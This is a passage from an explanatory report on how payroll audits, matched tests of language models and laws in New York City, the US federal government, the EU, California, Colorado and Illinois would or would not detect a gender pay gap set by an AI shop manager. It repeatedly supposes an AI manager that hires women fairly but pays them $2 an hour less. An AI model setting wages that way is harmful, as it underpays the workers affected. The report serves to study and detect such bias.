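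The study reports the gap between men and women only as "n/s" (not significant), with no confidence interval, so readers cannot see directly how large a gap it might have missed. Its results on race offer a rough guide. Among assistant professors, the model detected a shortfall of $1,591 for one racial group, so it would probably have detected a gap between men and women of about $2,000. Among full professors, the smallest racial difference it detected was $9,266. The comparison is inexact because those racial groups were smaller than the groups of men and women, but a gap of a few thousand dollars among full professors could have gone unnoticed.

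#### What adjusting for rank removed

Half of the men were full professors, but only 32% of the women were. Full professors earned an average of $186,320 and assistant professors $114,232. If everyone had earned the average for their rank, men would have averaged about $153,400 and women about $141,800. The difference in rank alone would produce a gap of about $11,600, or 7.6%, and none of it would appear in the study's estimate for sex.

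Some of this has an innocent explanation, since an average of 20.2 years had passed since the men finished their degrees, compared with 16.3 for the women. But women who became full professors took 9.9 years from their first appointment to be promoted to that rank, compared with 8.8 for men. In the model for full professors, each extra year was associated with $3,086 less pay, so the women's slower promotion accounts for about $3,400 of salary. If the university promoted women more slowly because of their sex, the explained part of the pay gap would include $3,400 that resulted from discrimination.

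Edwards and Lu also predicted each person's salary with a model that left out sex and race. They found that 9% of the women and 11% of the men earned at least 15% less than predicted. They attribute such differences to the quality and productivity of people's work, which they could not measure. But unfair treatment of one professor would look the same in the data, so administrators, deans and department heads then review the individual salaries.

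The University of Michigan's audit shows how far adjustment can shrink a pay gap. The University Record's *Latest salary study shows parity for men and women faculty* (2025) reports a raw gap of 12.3% among 2,174 professors and an adjusted gap of under 1%, which was not statistically significant. "Parity" in the headline refers to the adjusted gap. A reader's comment below the article quotes figures from the full study, in which 60% of the men and 44% of the women were full professors.

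An employer that corrects a pay gap also needs to check again later, because new hires and raises can reopen it. McMaster University in Canada corrected salaries in 2015 to close a gender pay gap and has repeated the analysis several times since. In the university's *Update Analysis of Gender Pay of MUFA* (2025), women's average and median pay was still lower than men's before statistical adjustment, although every earlier follow-up had found that the 2015 correction resolved the original disparity.

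### How an audit can go wrong

#### Leaving out a relevant factor

Suppose night shifts pay $2 an hour extra, and 50% of men but only 20% of women work them. An audit that ignores shifts will find a gap even if men and women earn the same for each shift:

false gap = value of the factor × difference between men and women = $2 × 0.30 = $0.60

A regression can also underestimate discrimination. In an example from the National Academies, women are more skilled than men on average, but the expert has no data on skill. The women should have been earning more than the men, and the regression doesn't account for that.

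An employer can always name another factor that the auditor left out. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a regression may help prove discrimination even if it leaves out some measurable factors. An appeals court went further in *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988) and required the employer to show that the missing factors would have weakened the result.

#### Adjusting for a factor that bias has shaped

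If managers underrate women's work, controlling for performance ratings hides part of the discrimination. In *Moussouris v. Microsoft* (2018), a judge accepted leaving out two variables that gender bias might have tainted. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York* (1988), the court accepted rank as a control because the university had shown that it did not discriminate in assigning initial ranks or promotions. The same reasoning applies to the grades in the earlier example.

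*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, 2018) proposes a remedy for these biases when decisions have a clear, measurable goal. The analyst estimates how well each decision would serve that goal, compares the groups after adjusting for this estimate alone, and then checks how far an unmeasured factor could change the result. Jung applied the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York City and found that traditional tests could mislead. The method would be harder to use on wages, because an employer would need a fair measure of what each worker contributes.

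An auditor can report the gap with and without adjusting for a doubtful factor, such as the pay an applicant requested. If the gap disappears only after adjusting for requests, the pay system may be turning lower requests into lower wages, as firms' offers did on Hired.com.

#### Studying only the people on the payroll

A payroll leaves out applicants the software rejected, candidates who turned down a low offer and employees who left. Suppose the men earn $24 on average, while five women earn $24 and five earn $22. The gap is $1. If three of the lower-paid women quit, the gap falls to 57 cents, even though nobody's pay changed.

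The Michigan researchers raised this possibility themselves, in a passage the reader's comment quotes. The university's gap had narrowed since 2012, but they pointed out that it could have narrowed because low-paid women were leaving at higher rates. An auditor of an AI manager can reduce the problem by studying every offer it made, including those that candidates declined, if the employer saved them.

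#### Splitting the workforce into groups that are too small

Suppose a company underpays women by 5% and employs ten men and ten women in each of 20 kinds of job. If pay typically varies by about 15% among people in the same job, a separate test for each job has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points and only about one chance in nine of detecting the gap. A single regression that compares men and women within jobs but uses all 400 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 5% gap is more than three times the standard error.

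A company could run the 20 tests and truthfully report that most of them found nothing significant. In *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the judges' manual, Kaye and Stern (2025) advise treating such results as inconclusive rather than negative.

### Why three employees are too few

The regression cannot give a reliable answer for Andon Market. Suppose Felix Johnson had ten years in retail, one of the women had two and the other had four. If we keep the arithmetic simple by using dollars instead of logarithms and controlling only for experience, the equation has three unknowns: the starting rate, the value of a year's experience and the effect of being a woman. Three wages are just enough to solve for them.

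Because the two women earn the same $22 with different amounts of experience, the solution gives experience no value and attributes Johnson's full $2 advantage to gender. If the woman with four years had earned 50 cents more, the solution would have valued each year at 25 cents and put the effect of gender at zero. The equation fits the wages perfectly in both cases, so there is no error from which to calculate a confidence interval. The equation would have no unique solution if the two women had the same experience, or if the auditor also controlled for Johnson's reported job as store lead.

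#### Pooling many sites

If the same AI manager ran many shops, an auditor could combine their payrolls but should compare men and women within each shop. Otherwise, a chain that paid everyone $24 in San Francisco and $18 in Fresno would seem to underpay women if a larger share of its men than of its women worked in San Francisco.

Suppose every shop employs one man and two women, and the difference between the man's wage and the women's average has a standard deviation of $2 across shops. An auditor would need 32 shops to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of $1 at the 5% significance level. Detecting a gap of 50 cents would take 126 shops.

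These figures apply only if the shops are independent and use the same system. Shops with the same language model may have different instructions or wage budgets. If head office changed every wage offer by the same rule, 126 shops would be much less informative than they seem. The auditor also needs data from every shop, or a random sample of them, because using only shops that made the news would overstate the gap. It would also be sensible to report how the gap varies between shops.

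A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for missing information. If the men in these shops usually have more experience and nobody recorded it, pooling a thousand payrolls gives a precise estimate that still counts the effect of experience as part of the gender gap. *Evaluating Gender Wage Inequality in Academia using Causal Inference Methods* (2025) pooled data on 12,039 professors across the University of North Carolina system. Women earned about 6% less than men of comparable rank, discipline, research output and experience, and the gap varied with career stage and research output. This adjusted gap is much larger than Michigan's. The large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but unmeasured differences could still account for some of the gap.

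### Statistical significance in court

American courts often cite a rule of thumb from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The federal government accused a school district near St. Louis of refusing to hire Black teachers. Over two school years, the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of whom were Black.

The Court compared this figure with the number expected if the district had hired without regard to race. It repeated a rule from an earlier case that, in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes random selection a doubtful explanation. Statisticians would call these standard errors. Kaye and Stern calculate that chance alone would produce a difference of more than two standard errors about 5% of the time, and more than three about 0.3%.

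| Area used for comparison | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Difference from the actual 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| County and city of St. Louis | 15.4% | 62 | More than six standard deviations |
| County only | 5.7% | 23 | Less than two standard deviations |

The outcome depended on whether the city belonged in the comparison, so the Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide. It added that it was not requiring precise calculations of statistical significance. A pay auditor makes a similar choice when deciding which jobs are comparable.

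By this rule, the grading in the earlier example would look suspicious. In that example, 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women were graded senior, a difference of 2.8 standard deviations. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the men might still have been better qualified.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to a gap's size, because even a tiny gap becomes significant in a large enough workforce. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), the workers' statistics would have occurred by chance only 1 time in 50,000, but only about 50 fewer older workers were hired than expected, out of nearly 7,300. The appeals court did not let the claim go to trial. But another appeals court held in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) that workers can make an initial case of disparate impact by showing statistical significance, without also showing that the difference is large enough to matter in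 practice.

Courts are also cautious about small samples. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court said that an employer accused of a regular practice of discrimination may answer that it made "too few employment decisions" to justify that inference. Kaye and Stern note that small samples can still produce significant results, and that exact methods exist for analyzing them. But tests on small samples often miss real differences, and their assumptions are hard to check. A small sample would not prevent the women at Andon Market from bringing an equal-pay claim, for which one comparator can be enough.

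### What payroll audits and matched tests can each detect

The National Academies manual describes an ideal study of pay discrimination, which would randomly assign equally productive men and women to identical jobs, and adds that lawyers' experts almost never get one. A matched test of a language model comes close to this ideal. A payroll cannot isolate the effect of a gender cue as that test does, because real men and women differ in many other ways, but it shows whether women were paid less.

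| What happens | Matched test | Payroll audit |
|---|---|---|
| The model offers less when it sees a woman's name | Detects it and identifies the cause | Can detect a gap but not prove the cause |
| Offers follow requests, and women ask for less | Misses it if both versions request the same pay | Detects it, unless the auditor adjusts for requests |
| The model rejects more women at screening | Detects it if the test includes screening | Misses it |
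| Staff change the model's offers | Misses it | Detects any resulting gap |
| Men get larger raises after they are hired | Misses it if the test covers only starting pay | Detects it |

Using both a matched test of starting offers and a payroll audit helps to locate a problem. If the matched test finds no gap but the payroll has one, the auditor should look at requests, job assignments, raises and changes made by staff. If the matched test finds that the model offers women less but the payroll has no raw gap, the women hired may be better qualified than the men, in which case they are underpaid. Or someone may be correcting the offers before they go out, and a payroll gap could appear if that person stopped.

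## Audits that the law requires

Employers can choose to run matched tests or payroll audits, but the checks that laws require are narrower. Most examine who gets hired or promoted, not what those people earn. A hypothetical AI manager that hires women as readily as men but pays them $2 an hour less shows what each law would miss.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool and publish a summary of the audit. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

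The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio* for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 24% ÷ 30%, or 0.80. If the employer offers the selected men $24 an hour and the selected women $22, the ratio is still 0.80, because the formula doesn't include wages. If the tool had selected 30 women, the employer could publish a ratio of 1.00 while paying every one of them less than the men.

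When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison can hide a large difference in scores. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women. Half the men score 90 and half score 40, while half the women score 70 and half score 20. The median is 55, and half of each group scores above it, so the ratio is 1.00 even though women score 20 points lower on average. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of discrimination tests for AI agents, measures scores as well as decisions for this reason. It also checks whether an agent requires more evidence about candidates from some groups, which the city's audits do not examine.

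Combining employers can hide differences too. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that one audit may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. If one employer selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another does the reverse, each has a ratio of 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 1.00.

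The law requires no action if the result is poor, although other laws against discrimination still apply. It has no minimum employer size, so it would cover a three-person shop in the city if the shop used such a tool. Such a shop would have too few applicants for a meaningful ratio, but its auditor could use test data instead. The city has set no requirements for test data, so the auditor could also run a matched test and report pay offers, neither of which the law requires.

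#### Who complies

Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions. An employer can decide it needs no audit if it believes its recruiters give more weight to their own judgment than to the tool.

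In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Since all 32 had published audits, they may well have been more careful than the average employer.

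The state auditors also called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. One caller was sent to the employer accused of the violation, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up its own way of looking for violators. Because most of the test calls were misrouted, the low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

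### The federal four-fifths guideline

Federal agencies have used the same ratio since 1978. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978), they generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the first step in a disparate impact case. The women's ratio of 0.80 in the earlier example just meets this standard. If 23 women had been selected instead of 24, the ratio would have been 0.77, which is below it.

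Under the guidelines, a larger shortfall may not count as adverse impact if it involves few people and is not statistically significant. Agencies can then look at results over a longer period or from similar employers.

Suppose ten men and ten women apply to a shop that hires five people. If it hires three men and two women, the women's ratio is 0.67, and if it hires two men and three women, the men's ratio is 0.67. Five hires cannot split evenly, so one group's ratio will always be below four-fifths.

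The same threshold can be too lenient for a large employer. A chain that hires 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.83, but the difference is almost eight standard errors, far more than chance would produce. The guidelines therefore allow agencies to act on smaller differences that are significant both statistically and in practice.

The four-fifths guideline concerns selection, not wages, so it could expose an AI manager that promoted too few women to lead jobs, but not one that promoted women fairly and paid them less. It also would not cover a three-person employer, since Title VII, the law behind it, applies only to employers with at least 15 employees.

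#### The retreat from disparate impact

The guideline may soon be rescinded. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in a June 9 opinion that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The EEOC has since sent a plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027. None appears to have come out by early December.

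Former agency leaders dispute the Justice Department's reasoning, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They object that it relies on an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. They also criticize the department's proposal that courts presume selection methods are job-related.

Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that workers can still bring disparate impact claims without the guidelines. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, for example, is private and does not depend on the EEOC. The retreat also doesn't change the law on disparate treatment, so an AI manager that lowers an offer because it sees a woman's name still violates federal law. The retreat matters more when an AI manager gives everyone what they ask for, because women who earn less under that rule can expect little help from federal agencies in challenging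 it as disparate impact.

The EEOC also wants to stop collecting workforce data. Private companies with at least 100 employees must report each year how many people they employ by sex, race and type of job. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*, report that the agency voted 2–1 in July to propose ending this requirement. The reports don't include wages, so they can't reveal unequal pay for the same job, but they can show that a company has few women in its senior jobs.

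### Pay reports in the European Union

The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, comes closest to requiring a payroll audit. It applies whether a person or a program sets the pay. Employers have to report the average and median pay gaps across their whole workforce, and the average gap within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value.

The duty depends on the employer's size:

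| Workers | First report due | Frequency afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | June 7, 2027 | Every year |
| 150 to 249 | June 7, 2027 | Every three years |
| 100 to 149 | June 7, 2031 | Every three years |
| Fewer than 100 | None, unless national law adds one | None |

If average pay for women and men in any category differs by at least 5%, the employer must justify the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria or correct it within six months. If it does neither, it must carry out a *joint pay assessment*, in which it reviews its pay with the workers' representatives.

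The pay gap at Andon Market is 8.3%, above the threshold, but the shop is far too small to be required to report it. A European chain of 60 such shops would have 180 workers and would have to file its first report in 2027. Unlike New York's audit, that report would show the pay gap if an AI manager hired women fairly but paid them less.

An employer could still underpay women without reaching 5%. If men earned $24 an hour and women in the same category earned $22.90, the gap would be 4.6%, or $2,200 over a year of full-time work. The 5% test also applies only within categories. If an employer hired most of the men as leads and most of the women as assistants, the resulting gap would appear in the report but would not trigger an assessment.

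Some of the directive's duties apply to employers of every size. Lewis Silkin's *EU Pay Transparency Directive 2026 employer compliance* (2026) explains that employers must tell applicants the starting pay or pay range early enough to negotiate, and may not ask about past pay. Each rule addresses one way a gap can start. Telling applicants the range resembles the change that closed the gap in pay requests at Hired.com. Workers can also ask for the average pay of women and men who do the same work as them.

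These rights depend largely on national laws, and most countries are late. Only Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta met the deadline of June 7, 2026, according to Trusaic's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a page updated in November. National Law Review's *Pay Transparency Compliance Underway Across the EU* (2026) reported that Greece had also finished by early August. Simpson and Dian-Hansell found in *The Transposition Deadline Has Passed And Most Member States Missed It* that ten countries, including Germany and Spain, had not published a draft in June. The European Commission can take late countries to court, but in the meantime a private employer in one of them generally has no duty to report under the directive.

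### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers software used to recruit and select people, and to decide on promotion, dismissal and the terms of employment, including pay. It classes most such systems as high-risk, though Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every system used in employment qualifies.

The company that develops a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check its data for possible bias, and design it to keep logs automatically and allow human oversight. An employer that uses the system must keep the logs for at least six months. A firm that built an AI manager on another company's language model and used it to run its own shops would probably have both sets of duties, however few people it employed.

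Developers of employment systems assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. The Act doesn't require anyone to compare women's and men's wages. A careful developer might find our imaginary manager's bias while testing for risks, and the logs would help anyone who wanted to replay its decisions, but the gap could still go unnoticed.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027 for employment systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

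### American state rules

#### California

California's Civil Rights Council regulations on automated decisions took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to software that makes, or helps make, decisions about hiring, promotion or pay. Employers don't have to audit the software. But if a worker sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results.

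The regulations, which apply to employers with at least five employees, also require them to keep applications and data from automated decisions for four years. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's workers, and it probably has at least five employees when its own staff are included. If so, it has to keep the data behind the wages Luna set until at least the spring of 2030, so an investigator could examine the original decisions long after the shop has changed models.

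Separately, private employers with at least 100 employees must send the state a yearly report on average and median hourly pay by sex, race and job category. The reports could reveal lower pay for women, but the job categories are broad and the figures are unadjusted, so a gap might reflect women and men doing different jobs. The law firm Jackson Lewis warns that these state reports build largely on the federal reporting system that the EEOC wants to end.

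#### Colorado and Illinois

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have required employers to assess the impact of their systems, but it never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that applies from January 1, 2027. It drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

Colorado's new law covers tools used in hiring, promotion and pay, and it requires notices, records and a process for human review, according to Law and the Workplace's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026). If a tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role, CFO Dive reported. A woman who gets the job at $22 may not know that a man would have received $24, so unlike a rejected applicant, she may not know that the decision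 went against her. Nobody is required to compare the two offers.

Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, and requires employers to notify workers when they use AI in those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The prohibition covers the terms of employment, including pay, and applies even to employers with one employee. The law would make our imaginary manager's conduct illegal, but it does not require an audit that would find that conduct.

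#### Individually tailored wages

The Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026) would have banned employers from using algorithms to set individual wages based on surveillance data, such as inferences about a worker's personal characteristics or online behavior. Employers could still have based wages on seniority or job tasks if they told workers what data they used. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Polis vetoed it on June 2.

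Such a ban would have covered software that predicts the lowest wage each person will accept. Because it would have restricted the method, nobody would have had to measure the resulting pay gap. A New York senator introduced a similar bill in February, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026). No state appears to have a limit of this kind in force.

### Should audits be mandatory?

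The main argument for mandatory audits is that people who are underpaid usually have no way to find out. Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins (2026) argue in *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers* that workers often cannot tell how the software that manages them decides their pay, which can let bias continue. Employers who test their systems voluntarily can keep the results private. In the Workday case, the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, and DLA Piper suggests that employers have their audits reviewed under the same privilege.

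A badly designed audit can do harm by letting an employer advertise a perfect impact ratio while underpaying women. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) calls the ratio "limited and misleading" when it is the only measure of fairness. Also reporting the average wage offered to each group would be a small change, because the auditor already has to sort applicants by sex.

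Employers object to the time and money that audits take. The EEOC (2026) similarly argues for ending its workforce reports because it considers their burdens greater than their benefits. The burden is heaviest for small firms. Lawmakers can reduce it by exempting them, as the EU does from pay reports, or by letting employers share an audit, as New York does. Sharing works better for a matched test of a language model that several employers use than for a payroll audit, because employers with the same model may still pay people differently. Exempting small firms leaves a worker at a shop like Andon Market with only her own equal-pay claim.

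An auditor needs to know applicants' sex, and often their race, which some would rather not disclose. New York does not let auditors guess, so people who decline to answer are counted as "unknown". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU has made bias checks easier by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to carry them out. A matched test avoids the problem because its applicants are fictitious.

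Pay reports can reveal what one person earns when a group is small. In a shop with one man, the average pay for men is his wage. The Pay Transparency Directive lets countries limit such figures to workers' representatives, labor inspectors or equality bodies, who can then advise a woman who works there without disclosing what her colleague earns.

Suppose a job category has ten men and ten women, pay varies by about 15% from person to person, and the employer ignores gender. Chance alone will produce a gap of at least 5% in either direction about 46% of the time. With 200 men and 200 women, that falls to about 0.1%. A fixed 5% threshold is therefore a poor test for small categories, and an employer with many of them will probably exceed it in at least one by chance.

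An employer whose gap exceeds the threshold only has to explain or correct it, which is reasonable when the evidence is weak. Regulators could also require a confidence interval for each gap, to guard against both false reassurance and false alarms.

### What each law covers

The last column of the table refers to the AI manager that hires women fairly but pays them less. The column before it assumes a business with three employees in total, located where the law applies.

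| Law | Covers selection | Covers pay | Reaches a three-person shop | Would a required check find the pay gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Federal four-fifths guideline (rescission pending) | Yes | No | No, 15 employees or more | No |
| EU Pay Transparency Directive, pay reports (from June 2027) | No | Yes | No, 100 workers or more | Yes, if the employer is large enough |
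| EU Pay Transparency Directive, workers' right to pay information | No | Yes | Yes, once in national law | Only if a worker asks |
| EU AI Act, employment rules (from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, through the developer's own testing |
| California automated-decision regulations | Yes | Yes | No, five employees or more | No required audit |
| California pay data reports | No | Yes | No, 100 employees or more | Probably, but without adjustment for different jobs |
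| Colorado's 2026 AI law (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | Apparently | No required audit |
| Illinois AI rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No required audit |
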